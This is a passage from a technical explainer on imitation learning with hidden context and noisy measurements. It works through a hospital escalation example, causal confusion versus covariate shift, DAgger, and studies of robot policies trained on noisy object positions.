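The variable s measures how far blood pressure is below its usual value. The clinicians escalate if s + u ≥ 1, or equivalently if u ≥ 1 − s. A policy that doesn't have u escalates if the probability that u ≥ 1 − s is at least 50%. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, this happens exactly when the policy's average for u is at least 1 − s, and the policies differ only in that average.

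For the interventional target, it is the population mean, 0, whatever the pressure. The condition 0 ≥ 1 − s holds when s ≥ 1, so the boundary is s = 1.

The state-only clone escalates when the average illness U among patients with pressure s is at least 1 − s. S has the same form as a noisy reading of U, with a reliability ratio of 1/(1 + 1), so this average is s/2. The clone therefore escalates when s/2 ≥ 1 − s, or s ≥ 2/3. This is a milder drop in pressure than the interventional target requires, because patients with lower pressure were also sicker in the clone's training data.

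For the state-and-measurement clone, the average combines the population mean of 0, the vital sign s and the reading w, each weighted by one over its variance. All the weights are 1, so the average is (0 + s + w)/3. The condition (s + w)/3 ≥ 1 − s then simplifies to 4s + w ≥ 3.

For a patient with s = 0.8, the state-only clone escalates and the interventional target does not. For this patient, the state-and-measurement clone escalates if the reading is at least −0.2, and the clinicians escalate if the true illness is at least 0.2.

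About 8 percent of patients have an s between 0.667 and 1, where the state-only clone and the interventional target disagree. This gap is wider when the vital sign follows illness more closely. If the noise in S had a variance of 9, pressure would be a weak indicator of illness, and the clone's boundary would be s ≥ 0.91. With a variance of 0.25, the boundary would be s ≥ 0.56. As the gap widens, the clone also agrees with the clinicians more often.

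More data would not move any of these lines, but a change in the population mean would. If the mean rose to 1, the interventional target would become s ≥ 0, so the target depends on the population even though it does not depend on the sensor.

### Changing only the sensor

If the second hospital has the same patients and equally skilled clinicians, but its lactate readings have a noise variance of 4, the reading's weight falls from 1 to 1/4. The best average becomes (s + w/4)/(1 + 1 + 1/4) = (4s + w)/9. A clone trained on plenty of data from the second hospital would escalate when 13s + w ≥ 9, while the old clone still escalates when 4s + w ≥ 3. For a patient with s = 0.6 and a reading of 1, the old clone escalates (3.4 is above 3), but the new one does not (8.8 is below 9). Relative to the vital sign, the old clone gives the reading more than three times the influence it should now have.

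An offset has a different effect. If the new analyzer has the old noise but reads 1 too high, the clone's boundary moves down by 0.25 for every patient. For example, it moves from s = 0.75 to s = 0.5 for a patient whose reading would have been 0 and is now 1. The clone then escalates for 38 percent of patients instead of 32 percent, while the clinicians still escalate for 33 percent.

The interventional target and the state-only clone are unaffected because neither uses W. But a stable policy can still be far from the expert's, so the table gives the share of patients for whom each policy disagrees with the clinicians.

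| Sensor | State-and-measurement clone | Same clone, refitted | State-only clone | Interventional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.5% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 11.3% |
| Noise variance 4 | 10.6% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 11.3% |
| Offset of +1 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 11.3% |

With the noisier sensor, dropping the measurement would have been better than keeping it. With the offset, the clone is still the best of the policies trained in the first hospital, even though the offset is as large as the standard deviation of illness. The clone does no worse than the interventional target in either case, and would do worse only if the noise variance were above about 5. Changes of sensor alone are therefore a weak argument for the interventional target in this example. The stronger argument comes from settings where pressure has a different relation to illness.

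An offset can do more damage when there are few possible actions and the policy relies heavily on the reading. Suppose a new analyzer gives high readings in 20 percent of the low-pressure hours with mild illness, 70 percent of those with moderate illness and 90 percent of those with severe illness, up from 5, 40 and 80 percent. The number of high readings rises from 79 to 120. The old clone recommends aggressive escalation in all 120 hours, though only 45 involve severe illness. A refitted clone would recommend moderate escalation, which would match the clinicians' choice in 63 of those hours.

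In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged "ant" robot that has to find its way through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the learner has a compass whose readings are disturbed by the wind. After training, the researchers changed the distribution of the wind. In the medium-sized maze, a clone that received the compass readings reached the goal in 0 percent of attempts, compared with 77.9 percent for a clone without them and 87.6 percent for the expert. In the large maze, the clone with the compass succeeded in 0 percent of attempts and the clone without it in 39.8 percent.

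Tests under the original wind would not have revealed the danger. In the training curves that Tagor and colleagues report for three other imitation methods, the versions with and without the compass earned similar returns. The versions with the compass sometimes did better, as one would expect from the Gaussian example.

The result needs careful interpretation as evidence about measurement error. The wind pushes both the robot and the compass, and Bo and Ghassami's graph rules out any common cause of the state and the reading other than the robot's orientation. The clone without the compass also received a short window of recent steps, so the two clones differed in more than the compass. The size of the gap also varied with the task. For a simulated humanoid with a vibration sensor that tremors disturb, the success rates in the medium maze were 5.4 percent with the sensor and 10.4 percent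 without. Tagor and colleagues attribute this smaller gap to the tremors disturbing the robot's movement less than the wind does.

No level of sensor noise makes the retrained state-and-measurement clone match the interventional target, s ≥ 1. As the noise in W shrinks to zero, the retrained clone's rule approaches s + w ≥ 1, which is the clinicians' own rule because w then equals u. As the noise grows without limit, the reading loses all influence and the rule approaches the state-only clone's s ≥ 0.667. Leaving out the measurement removes the dependence on the sensor, but the clone still relies on the first hospital's link between low pressure and illness. Including the measurement weakens that reliance, because the reading supplies some of the same information, but it makes the clone depend on the first hospital's analyzer.

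## What happens when other states are visited, or the same states for other reasons

In the first hospital, the link between low pressure and illness comes partly from physiology and partly from how staff treated each patient in the preceding hours. Bayes' rule separates both influences from the mix of patients:

P(U | S) ∝ P(S | U) × P(U).

P(U) is how common each level of illness is, and P(S | U) is how often patients at that level have the pressure in question. Bo and Ghassami point out that P(S | U) depends on the dynamics, meaning how this hour's illness, vital signs and treatment affect the next hour's illness and vital signs. It also depends on how often each earlier combination of vital signs and treatment occurred, and therefore on the policy used before.

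In the first hospital, pressure is low in 10 percent of hours with mild illness, 30 percent with moderate illness and 50 percent with severe illness. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients and its clinicians escalate by the same rule, but its nurses start a drug that raises blood pressure as soon as a patient looks ill. The drug corrects the pressure without curing the illness, so pressure is now low in 10 percent of hours at every level of illness. Out of 1,000 patient-hours, 100 have low pressure, of which 60 are mild, 30 moderate and 10 severe. The whole hospital has the same proportions, so low pressure no longer gives any information about illness. The state-only clone still recommends moderate escalation, which matches the clinicians in 30 of the 100 hours, whereas the interventional target, no escalation, matches them in 60.

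If the expert's rule stays the same, the setting affects the interventional target only through P(U). Bo and Ghassami prove that the probability of each action under do(S = s) can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in P(U). If the mix of patients moved from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 50, 35 and 15 percent, that sum would be 20 percentage points. At low pressure, no escalation leads moderate escalation by 30 points, so no escalation would remain the target.

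They add that the dynamics can change while P(U) stays about the same, but in their graph treatment affects later illness, so a policy that treats patients differently will usually change P(U) too. Their simulation is only weak evidence on this point. When they changed the dynamics, the state-only clone's error rose noticeably and the interventional target's error hardly changed. However, the hidden context alone determines the expert's action in that simulation, so the target is the same action in every state, and changing which states are visited can't change that action.

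### Reversing the link

The Gaussian example shows how far a clone can end up from the best policy. Previously, S was U plus noise, and the state-only clone escalated at s ≥ 0.667. If S is instead −U plus noise and everything else, including P(U), stays the same, the sickest patients tend to have the highest pressures, as might happen if they were all on strong drugs.

The average illness among patients with pressure s is now −s/2 instead of s/2. The best state-only policy escalates when −s/2 ≥ 1 − s, which gives s ≥ 2. The clone keeps its old boundary of 0.667. The interventional target uses the population mean of 0, so its boundary stays at 1. If the link between pressure and illness had disappeared instead of reversing, the best boundary would also have been 1.

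The table shows how often each policy disagrees with the clinicians.

| Policy | Link as in training | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| State-only clone | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| State-only clone, refitted | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| State-and-measurement clone | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| Interventional target | 11.3% | 18.2% |
| Never escalate | 32.7% | 15.9% |

Once the link reverses, the interventional target beats the state-only clone, an advantage that did not appear when only the sensor changed. But it only ties with the old state-and-measurement clone, whose lactate reading still points in the right direction. It also does worse than never escalating, so a stable policy is not necessarily a good one in the new setting. The refitted clone does best of the five, but it needs data from the new setting.

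### Slow because of ice, or slow because of traffic

The link can also break within the same hospital. Once a clone replaces the expert, the clone's past actions help determine which states occur, and those actions don't depend on the hidden context the way the expert's did.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down in icy conditions, even where they can't see the ice. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the road is icy on 20 of 100 trips, and drivers go slowly on 18 of those and on 8 of the 80 dry ones. The clone cannot detect ice and drives slowly or fast for unrelated reasons, such as traffic.

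| Who is driving | Chance of ice at low speed | Chance of ice at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 69% | 3% |
| Clone | 20% | 20% |

At high speed, the clone brakes as experts do on roads that are almost certainly dry, but one in five of its own fast trips is on ice.

A second example from Vuorio and colleagues shows how this mistake can reinforce itself. One of five slot machines pays out with probability 3/4, and the other four pay out with probability 1/4. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The clone receives the full history of plays and payouts, but this is empty at the start, so its first play is random.

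If the clone plays machine 1 and gets nothing, the probability that machine 1 is the good one should fall from 20 to 8 percent. But in the demonstrations, a play of machine 1 was six times as likely when machine 1 was the good one. A clone fitted to those demonstrations therefore multiplies the odds by 6 for the play and divides them by 3 for the failure. Machine 1 then seems twice as likely as each other machine to be the good one, and its probability rises to 33 percent. A second failure on the same machine raises it to 50 percent. Dropping the factor of 6 fixes the error, because only the payouts are evidence about the machines, not the clone's own plays. Ortega and colleagues derive the same correction by treating the clone's actions as interventions.

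Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call the resulting repetition latching. They simulated a similar problem with five options for 2,000 steps, running each setting 100 times. Depending on the noise in the feedback and in the expert's choices, the clone either matched the expert or repeated its first choice indefinitely, and that choice was right one time in five. A slight change in either noise level could switch the outcome. More reliable feedback can prevent latching because each failure then counts for more. If payouts were wrong only 1 percent of the time, a failure would divide the odds by 99, easily outweighing the factor of 6. Less reliable experts also made cloning safer, since their choices are weaker evidence about the hidden context.

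### Compounding error

Compounding error, the build-up of mistakes as a clone drifts into unfamiliar states, also arises because the clone's actions determine which states it visits, but it can occur without hidden context. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the standard bound. If a clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The paper cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes its next input. By the formula for that example, an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps leads to about 29 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if errors did not compound.

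More demonstrations help here because they lower ε and cover more states. A clone that had learned the expert's rule exactly would never make the first mistake. In the icy-road case, however, the record already includes plenty of slow and fast driving, and the clone's response is already the best one available for the expert's own trips, so a thousand more recorded trips would not change it. On a real road, one problem can lead to the other, since a car that goes too fast on ice may skid into a position that no expert ever demonstrated.

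### Causal confusion and the reply to it

De Haan and colleagues gave the most influential account of such failures and introduced the term "causal confusion" in their paper's title. They recreated the dashboard-light problem by adding the expert's previous action to the clone's input. They tested this in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, in a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, and in three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The comparison clone had the same architecture and demonstrations, but random noise replaced the previous action in its input. In the games, it saw the original screen without the number.

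The clones with and without the previous action as an input both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they were in control, the clone with the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, that clone had the lower held-out loss and still earned less reward. Statistics from MountainCar suggest why a clone would rely on the previous action as a shortcut. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two variables the expert used.

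Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept the pattern but reject the causal explanation. The supposed common cause in these experiments is the previous state and action, and both are recorded. Cloning converges to the expert's rule when nothing is hidden and unlimited data covers every situation. They cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that imitation is always possible if expert and learner can use the same policies. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs, which gets worse because the clone's actions affect its later inputs. A clone with limited data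 or an unsuitable model comes to rely on the previous action, which predicts the next one well until the clone makes its first mistake. If that mistake is to brake, the clone keeps braking because it has just braked.

They divide problems into three regimes. In the table, C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert, and cost is the number of disagreements with the expert.

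| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's rule? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Largest extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes, once the two act alike | Falls to zero | More data and a flexible model |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, though perhaps rarely | TCε, or T²ε if smaller | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not always | T²ε | Further questions to the expert |

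When everything is on record, the gap between de Haan's two clones should close with more data and better training if Spencer and colleagues are right. On de Haan's account, the clone still stays fragile as long as it uses an input that did not influence the expert. The published evidence is mixed. Some of de Haan's gaps did narrow with more demonstrations, and Spencer and colleagues report reasonable results from repeating experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak. They also show plain cloning coming close to the expert on standard tests with 25 demonstrations, scoring 3,258 points on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. But the standard tests do not include the previous action among the inputs, so these results don't settle the question about it.

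The disagreement mostly disappears when the context is hidden. Spencer and colleagues concede that a common cause missing from the record would lead to poor performance even with infinite data. They would still call the result covariate shift, but that term fits the icy road poorly. In ordinary covariate shift, inputs occur more or less often but the right response to each stays the same. On the icy road, the expert's average response to a given speed changes because the chance of ice at that speed has changed. One of their methods for the Goldilocks regime gives more weight to recorded states that the learner visits often. Doing this with the 74 fast trips in the record would not help, since only 2 were icy.

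Later work has begun to combine the accounts. Swamy and colleagues treat the missing context as the reason the clone can't represent the expert's rule, and latching as the covariate shift that follows. They also tested a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner was told only whether the robot was running too fast or too slow. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average.

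*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that the problem remains open under either name. Its examples include driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot arms that respond to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix, and no one has shown that a fix for one case works for another. In the paper's own system, part of the network can reproduce its training target exactly by copying an input, so more data of the same kind does not remove the shortcut. This is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' result, which requires data in which the copied input and the right answer sometimes differ.

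### What asking the expert again repairs

DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, changes which states the training data contain. Each round adds the expert's choices for the states that the latest policy reached, and the next policy trains on everything collected so far. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the number of disagreements with the expert is at most Tε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best policy the learner could have chosen, measured on the states visited during training. This bound grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

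DAgger corrects compounding error because the expert shows how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. It also corrects the false signal from the clone's speed. An expert who can feel the road would label the clone's fast trips, a fifth of which are on ice, and the next policy would learn the average response for those trips. If the clone's speed is unrelated to ice, the chance of ice at any speed equals the overall 20 percent, and DAgger reaches the interventional target. If the clone's states still carry some information about the context, DAgger uses that information and reaches a different result.

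DAgger can require many expert answers. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn rewards comparable to those of a clone that was not given the previous action.

DAgger does not give the learner information about whether there is ice on a given trip. If the deciding variable is missing from the inputs, ε_N stays above zero however many answers the expert gives. In the Gaussian example with the reversed link, corrections from the new hospital would move a state-only policy's boundary from 0.667 to 2, but its decisions would still differ from the clinicians' 13.3 percent of the time, or in about three of the 24 hourly decisions in a day. The corrections must also come from someone who perceives the hidden context at that moment. A clinician who reviewed the database a week later would have the same vital signs as the clone and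 could not judge how ill the patient had looked.

A learner with a memory can sometimes get below this floor, because the results of its actions may reveal the hidden context. On the slot machines, it can identify the good one after enough payouts, but no method can succeed if the feedback is pure noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that methods that learn from their own runs, such as DAgger, can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are reversible. In their running task, DAgger with five steps of history predicted the expert's actions better over time than DAgger without it, whereas the same history had made cloning worse.

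These proofs assume a context that stays fixed throughout an episode. That may be reasonable for ice on a short drive, but a patient's illness changes from hour to hour, partly because of the treatment. The context must also affect what happens later in the episode. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers demonstrations recorded under a different distribution of the hidden context. It proves that if the context has no effect on how states change, those demonstrations are useless for imitation unless the learner also knows something about that distribution or the reward.

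## Robot policies trained on noisy object positions

While a person steers a robot arm toward a can, the arm's pose shows roughly where the can is, much as the drivers' speed showed whether there was ice on the road. The robot also has a direct but noisy reading of the can's position. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measures how cloned policies combine the pose with the reading, and what happens when the policy moves the arm rather than a person.

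In the notation used so far, U is the object's true position, W is the noisy reading of it, and S contains the inputs measured without error, mainly the gripper's position and orientation.

### Two tasks, two networks and one measure

Both tasks are simulations from robomimic, a collection that accompanies *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). In Square, the arm fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can it picks up a can and places it elsewhere. Each task has 200 demonstrations by proficient human operators. The nut's starting position varies along one axis, with a standard deviation of 33 mm, and the can's varies along two axes, with standard deviations of 71 and 100 mm.

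Malili added Gaussian noise to the object's position at every time step of the training data and left the demonstrators' actions unchanged. The noise had a standard deviation of 6, 12 or 24 mm, with additional levels of 9 and 18 mm for the Can task. Robotics researchers add such noise to make policies more tolerant of bad readings. *Play2Perfect* (2026) describes assembly policies that were trained with 1 cm of position noise and tolerated even more in simulation.

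Malili cloned the demonstrators with a plain feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) trained with squared loss, and with a diffusion policy, which gradually refines random numbers into a sequence of movements. Both output 16 movements at a time, and the diffusion policy executes eight of them before it takes a new reading. Malili trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

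The main measurement uses moments from 40 demonstrations, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the start and before any grasp. Malili shifted the reading by 5 mm in each direction, left the arm where it was, and calculated how much the policy's movement changed. α is this change divided by the corresponding change for a policy trained on exact readings. It is 1 if the policy responds to the reading as strongly as the one trained on exact readings, and 0 if it doesn't respond at all.

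### Why the usual formula failed

Malili wrote each prediction and its pass mark into a timestamped file before collecting the data. The first prediction used the reliability ratio for a learner that also has error-free inputs. A linear model fitted to the Square demonstrations could locate the nut from the gripper's pose to within about 30 mm, a variance of 900 mm². Noise of 12 mm has a variance of 144 mm², so the formula predicts an α of 900/(900 + 144), or 0.86, but the diffusion policies had an α of 0.23. Over seven noise conditions, the formula ranked the policies fairly well, but its average error was 0.245, so it missed the pass mark of 0.15.

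Better models of the demonstrations did not close the gap. The policies had not simply memorized the training scenes either, because they discounted the reading just as strongly when the nut was in a new place. The formula still worked on two simpler simulated tasks in which the only error-free input was how far the task had progressed. On one of them, a robot-arm task, its error was within 0.13 at all four noise levels.

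Malili's explanation is that the networks extract much more from the pose than the linear model does. Let m be the object position that the pose suggests to the network, V the variance of the error in m, and s² the variance of the noise in the reading. The position that the policy in effect steers toward is then

m + α(W − m), with α = V / (V + s²).

If α is 0.25 and the reading is 10 mm to the right of the position predicted from the pose, the policy steers toward a point 2.5 mm to the right of that prediction. The more precisely the pose predicts the position, the smaller V is and the less weight the policy gives the reading.

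### What V depends on

This is the reliability ratio again, except that V describes the trained network and can't be calculated from the demonstrations alone. Solving for V gives

V = s² × α / (1 − α).

For the diffusion policies on Square, this is 144 × 0.23/0.77, or about 43, so they act as if the pose located the nut to within 6.5 mm. The MLPs, trained on the same demonstrations, act as if the pose located it to within about 15 mm. With 24 mm of noise, the usual formula predicts an α of 0.60 for both networks, but the measured values were 0.315 for the MLP and 0.093 for the diffusion policy.

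V also depends on the amount of data. With 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, the MLP's α at 12 mm of noise was 0.36, 0.50 and 0.60, which implies clues accurate to about 9, 12 and 15 mm. The network acts as if its clue were more precise when it has less data. Malili attributes this to overfitting: with few demonstrations, the network fits the training positions more closely than it can locate an object in a new place, so it relies too much on the pose. More data reduces part of the shrinkage here, unlike in the infusion example, where the shrinkage to 0.8G was the same for any number of patients. Nobody has measured how much would remain after thousands of demonstrations.

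For the diffusion policies, the clue was nearly as accurate as its weight implied. Its actual error was 1.03 times the implied error in the training scenes and 1.27 times in new ones. The second figure is less certain because it rises to 1.52 when two estimates that Malili had clipped are excluded.

However, the networks do not always weight the reading sensibly. Along the axis where the nut's position varies by only 1.4 mm, a policy should give almost no weight to a reading with 12 mm of noise, and Malili calculates that α should be at most 0.05. The diffusion policies averaged 0.37, about the same as along the other axis.

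### Ten predictions from one noise level

If V stays the same when the noise changes, measuring α at one noise level is enough to predict it at any other. The diffusion policies on Can had an α of about 0.25 at 12 mm, so the clue from the pose had three times the weight of the reading. Doubling the noise quadruples s², which raises that ratio to 12 to 1 and lowers α to about 0.08. Halving the noise lowers the ratio to 3 to 4 and raises α to about 0.57. Malili did this calculation separately for each axis and time step and averaged the results, which gave slightly different numbers.

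| Task and network | Noise (mm) | Measured α | Predicted with the network's V | Predicted by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, MLP | 6 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square, MLP | 24 | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
| Square, diffusion | 24 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Can, MLP | 6 | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Can, MLP | 24 | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
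| Can, diffusion | 6 | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |

The average error was 0.025 with the network's V and 0.37 with the usual formula. Malili registered all ten predictions before training the corresponding policies.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because one method had access to an α from the same kind of network and the other did not. Malili notes that the tests could not distinguish this formula from other smooth curves through the 12 mm measurement. V also varies slightly. The largest error, for the diffusion policy on Square at 6 mm, implies a clue accurate to about 5 mm instead of 6.5 mm.

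### Shrinking toward the pose or toward the average

A simpler explanation for a low α could be that the network does not use the pose and overestimates the noise, which would pull every reading toward the object's average position. A large enough overestimate would produce the same α.

The two explanations differ in what the policy does with an exact reading. If W equals U, the error in the position the policy steers toward is

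(1 − α)(m − U).

A policy that shrinks toward the average has the same m wherever the can is. With an α of 0.25, it would treat a can 100 mm to the right of the average as if it were only 25 mm to the right. The error is −0.75 mm for every millimeter of distance from the average. If m comes from the pose, it moves with the can, and the error per millimeter should be only

−α × s² / Var(U).

This is −0.25 × 144/5,041, or −0.007, for the diffusion policies on Can along the axis with a spread of 71 mm. Malili measured −0.004 on this axis and −0.003 on the other. The measured values for both networks and both tasks were between −0.003 and −0.052, whereas shrinkage toward the average would give −0.37 to −0.75.

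This rules out the simpler explanation. It is weaker evidence that the networks calculate the best possible estimate from the pose, because any clue whose errors are unrelated to the can's position would also give a value near zero. The formula contained the wrong variance in its first test, on the MLP. Malili corrected it afterward, and the corrected version was on file before the diffusion data existed.

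### When the policy moves the arm

All these measurements put the arm where a demonstrator had steered it. In deployment, the policy's own movements determine the pose.

Suppose a miscalibrated camera places every can 10 mm too far to the right. At the start of the task, the arm is in its usual position, so the policy gets the same inputs as it would from a correct camera if the can were 10 mm further right. It therefore makes the same first movement, which puts the arm in the same pose, so the next inputs also match. This continues until the gripper touches something. If the policy is good at reaching cans wherever they are, it will miss this one by about 10 mm, however low its α is.

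In a simplified calculation, the protection from a low α weakens with each reading. Suppose α is 0.25 and the pose always indicates the position that the policy was steering for at the previous reading. The first reading shifts the policy's aim by 2.5 mm. Because the pose then reflects this error, the total shift grows to 4.4 mm at the second reading, 5.8 at the third and 9.4 at the tenth. The policy treats its own earlier movements as if a demonstrator had made them, which is the error that Ortega and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues analyze. This differs from the icy road example, where the clone's speed was unrelated to ice, because the pose repeats the errors of earlier readings.

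The clue from the arm's pose also differs from the hidden common cause in Bo and Ghassami's model. Illness lowers blood pressure no matter who treats the patient, so low pressure can remain a sign of illness after a clone takes over. By contrast, until the arm touches the can, the can's position affects the pose only through the demonstrator's movements. That link ends when the demonstrator stops controlling the arm, even if the sensor and the cans stay the same. Unlike the hidden cause, the can's position is recorded, though with noise, and a policy with exact readings would not need the clue.

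Malili tested the argument by adding a constant 10 mm offset to the readings while the policies controlled the arm. The test measured how far the offset moved the gripper's position when it began to close, compared with the policy trained on exact readings. This response was larger than α for all 24 noise-trained policies. Fifteen of them were competent enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for a clear comparison. Eight of the fifteen had a response of at least 0.80, the preset criterion for following the offset fully. The other seven had responses between α and 0.80, and for one of these the margin of error reached down to α.

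Malili had predicted that every policy would follow the offset fully, so the registered verdict was "mixed". A later check explains the in-between results for the MLPs. When Malili moved the real object by 10 mm and gave the policies exact readings, their aim shifted by nearly the same amount as with the offset, though slightly more in all 16 policies (the correlation was 0.94). The three in-between MLPs followed even the real object only 60 to 81 percent of the way, so they were slow to respond to any change in position, not protected against false readings. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so four of them may have kept some protection.

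### The cost of training with noise

The table shows how often the diffusion policies succeeded when they controlled the arm and received exact readings.

| Noise in training | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 6 mm | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 12 mm | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 24 mm | 0.22 | 0.43 |

When Malili added 12 mm of fresh random noise to each reading during testing, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the policies trained on exact readings. On Can, the noise-trained policies' success rates were 0.12 to 0.72 lower. This test addresses the concern that exact readings might be an unfair test for policies trained on noisy ones.

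In the infusion example, by contrast, the clone used each reading once, and the shrunken response of 0.8G was better than G on the sensor that produced the training data. A robot takes many readings as it approaches a can, and independent errors partly cancel. Malili found that even policies trained on exact readings combined several readings in this way, probably because they execute several movements between readings. Luijken and colleagues' advice against unusually precise training data therefore does not apply to these diffusion policies. It may still suit some MLPs, since on Square with noisy readings, noise-trained MLPs had success rates 0.17 to 0.30 higher than the others.

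Malili first noticed the link between α and success in data already collected, then tested it on new diffusion policies for Can, trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise. Before letting these policies control the arm, Malili used the measured α and a curve fitted to the earlier policies to predict success rates of 0.760 and 0.402. The policies succeeded in 91 and 45 of 120 attempts, or 0.758 and 0.375.

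This makes α a useful warning sign, but it does not show that a low α causes the failures. More training noise lowers α and may harm a policy in other ways. A curve based on the training noise alone predicts 0.747 and 0.397, which is about as accurate. Separating the effect of α from that of training noise would require comparing policies with the same training noise and different values of α, for example by varying the number of demonstrations.

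### Real cameras and image-based policies

Malili's noise was artificial, and in most tests it was independent from one time step to the next. In one test, errors persisted for a fraction of a second. The diffusion policies' α on Square, averaged over all three axes, was 0.273 in that test, compared with 0.187 for independent noise of the same size, although the formula predicts no difference.

Errors from real cameras are often persistent. *RoboCulture* (2025) derives the errors that result when a robot's record of its camera's position and angle is slightly wrong. The wrong position adds a constant offset, and the wrong angle adds an error that can grow in proportion to the object's distance. *SyncHeC* (2026) corrected a timing error, the delay between camera images and joint readings, in both training and use, which raised success on real robots by 8.1 percentage points over 1,800 paired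 trials.

In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random noise and constant offsets in object positions on a robot hand that assembles small objects. They trained their policies by trial and error in simulation, not by cloning, with 1 cm of random noise. In the two tasks they report in detail, performance stayed above 60 percent with 3 cm of random noise. But when the hand assembled a syringe, large constant offsets made the policy perform worse than one that received no information about the objects' positions.

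Calibration errors harm some policies much less than others. *Shadow* (2025) uses the camera's recorded position to draw masks over the robot in each image. Adding errors with standard deviations of 1 cm and 5 degrees to that record lowered success on a mug task from 98% to 64%, and doubling the errors lowered it to 20%. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) gives the camera's position to the policy as an extra input and leaves the images unchanged, and errors of 5 cm and 5 degrees lowered its success only from 52.6% to 50.4%. An image-based policy can often see the object and the gripper together, which Malili's policies could not.

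Nobody has tested Malili's formula on image-based policies, but several studies have found that they too rely heavily on the robot's pose. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a policy to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. With the same cameras but no pose input, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, tested when this reliance does harm by letting a policy with pose input take over from a camera-only policy for ten time steps during an assembly task. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeably reduced performance when the arm had to locate its target.

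More varied demonstrations can weaken the link between a robot's pose and the object. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) studied a two-armed robot that sometimes reached for an apple with the wrong hand because of its arms' starting position. Adding demonstrations that began near one position where the robot often failed raised its success rate there from 30 to 75 percent.

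Another possible remedy is to add noise to the gripper's pose instead of the object's position. Zhao and colleagues randomly shifted the gripper's recorded height by up to 5 cm during training, and their policy succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at 72 cm and 11 of 30 at 90 cm. Malili suggests the same remedy for the drop in performance of diffusion policies trained with noisy object positions, but has not tested it.

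## Which policy is the right target

Malili could compare each robot policy with one trained on exact readings. Hospital developers can't make that comparison, because the database never contains the true illness, so they have to choose a target policy. Bo and Ghassami argue for the interventional target, the action the expert would most often take if the state were set from outside. They favor it for its stability, and the main objection concerns accuracy at the hospital that will use the policy.

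### What the interventional target depends on

As long as clinicians follow the same rule, only a change in P(U), the mix of illness in the population, can alter the interventional target, so a new analyzer leaves it unchanged.

The target may stay the same even if P(U) differs. Bo and Ghassami's bound limits the change in each action's probability to d, the sum of the absolute changes in P(U) (the L1 distance). The true limit is d/2, because when probability moves from one level of illness to another, d counts it twice. The most probable action can lose at most d/2 and any other action can gain at most d/2, so the lead shrinks by at most d. The chosen action therefore stays the same whenever its lead at the first hospital is larger than d. Checking this requires an estimate of how ill both populations are, which neither database records directly.

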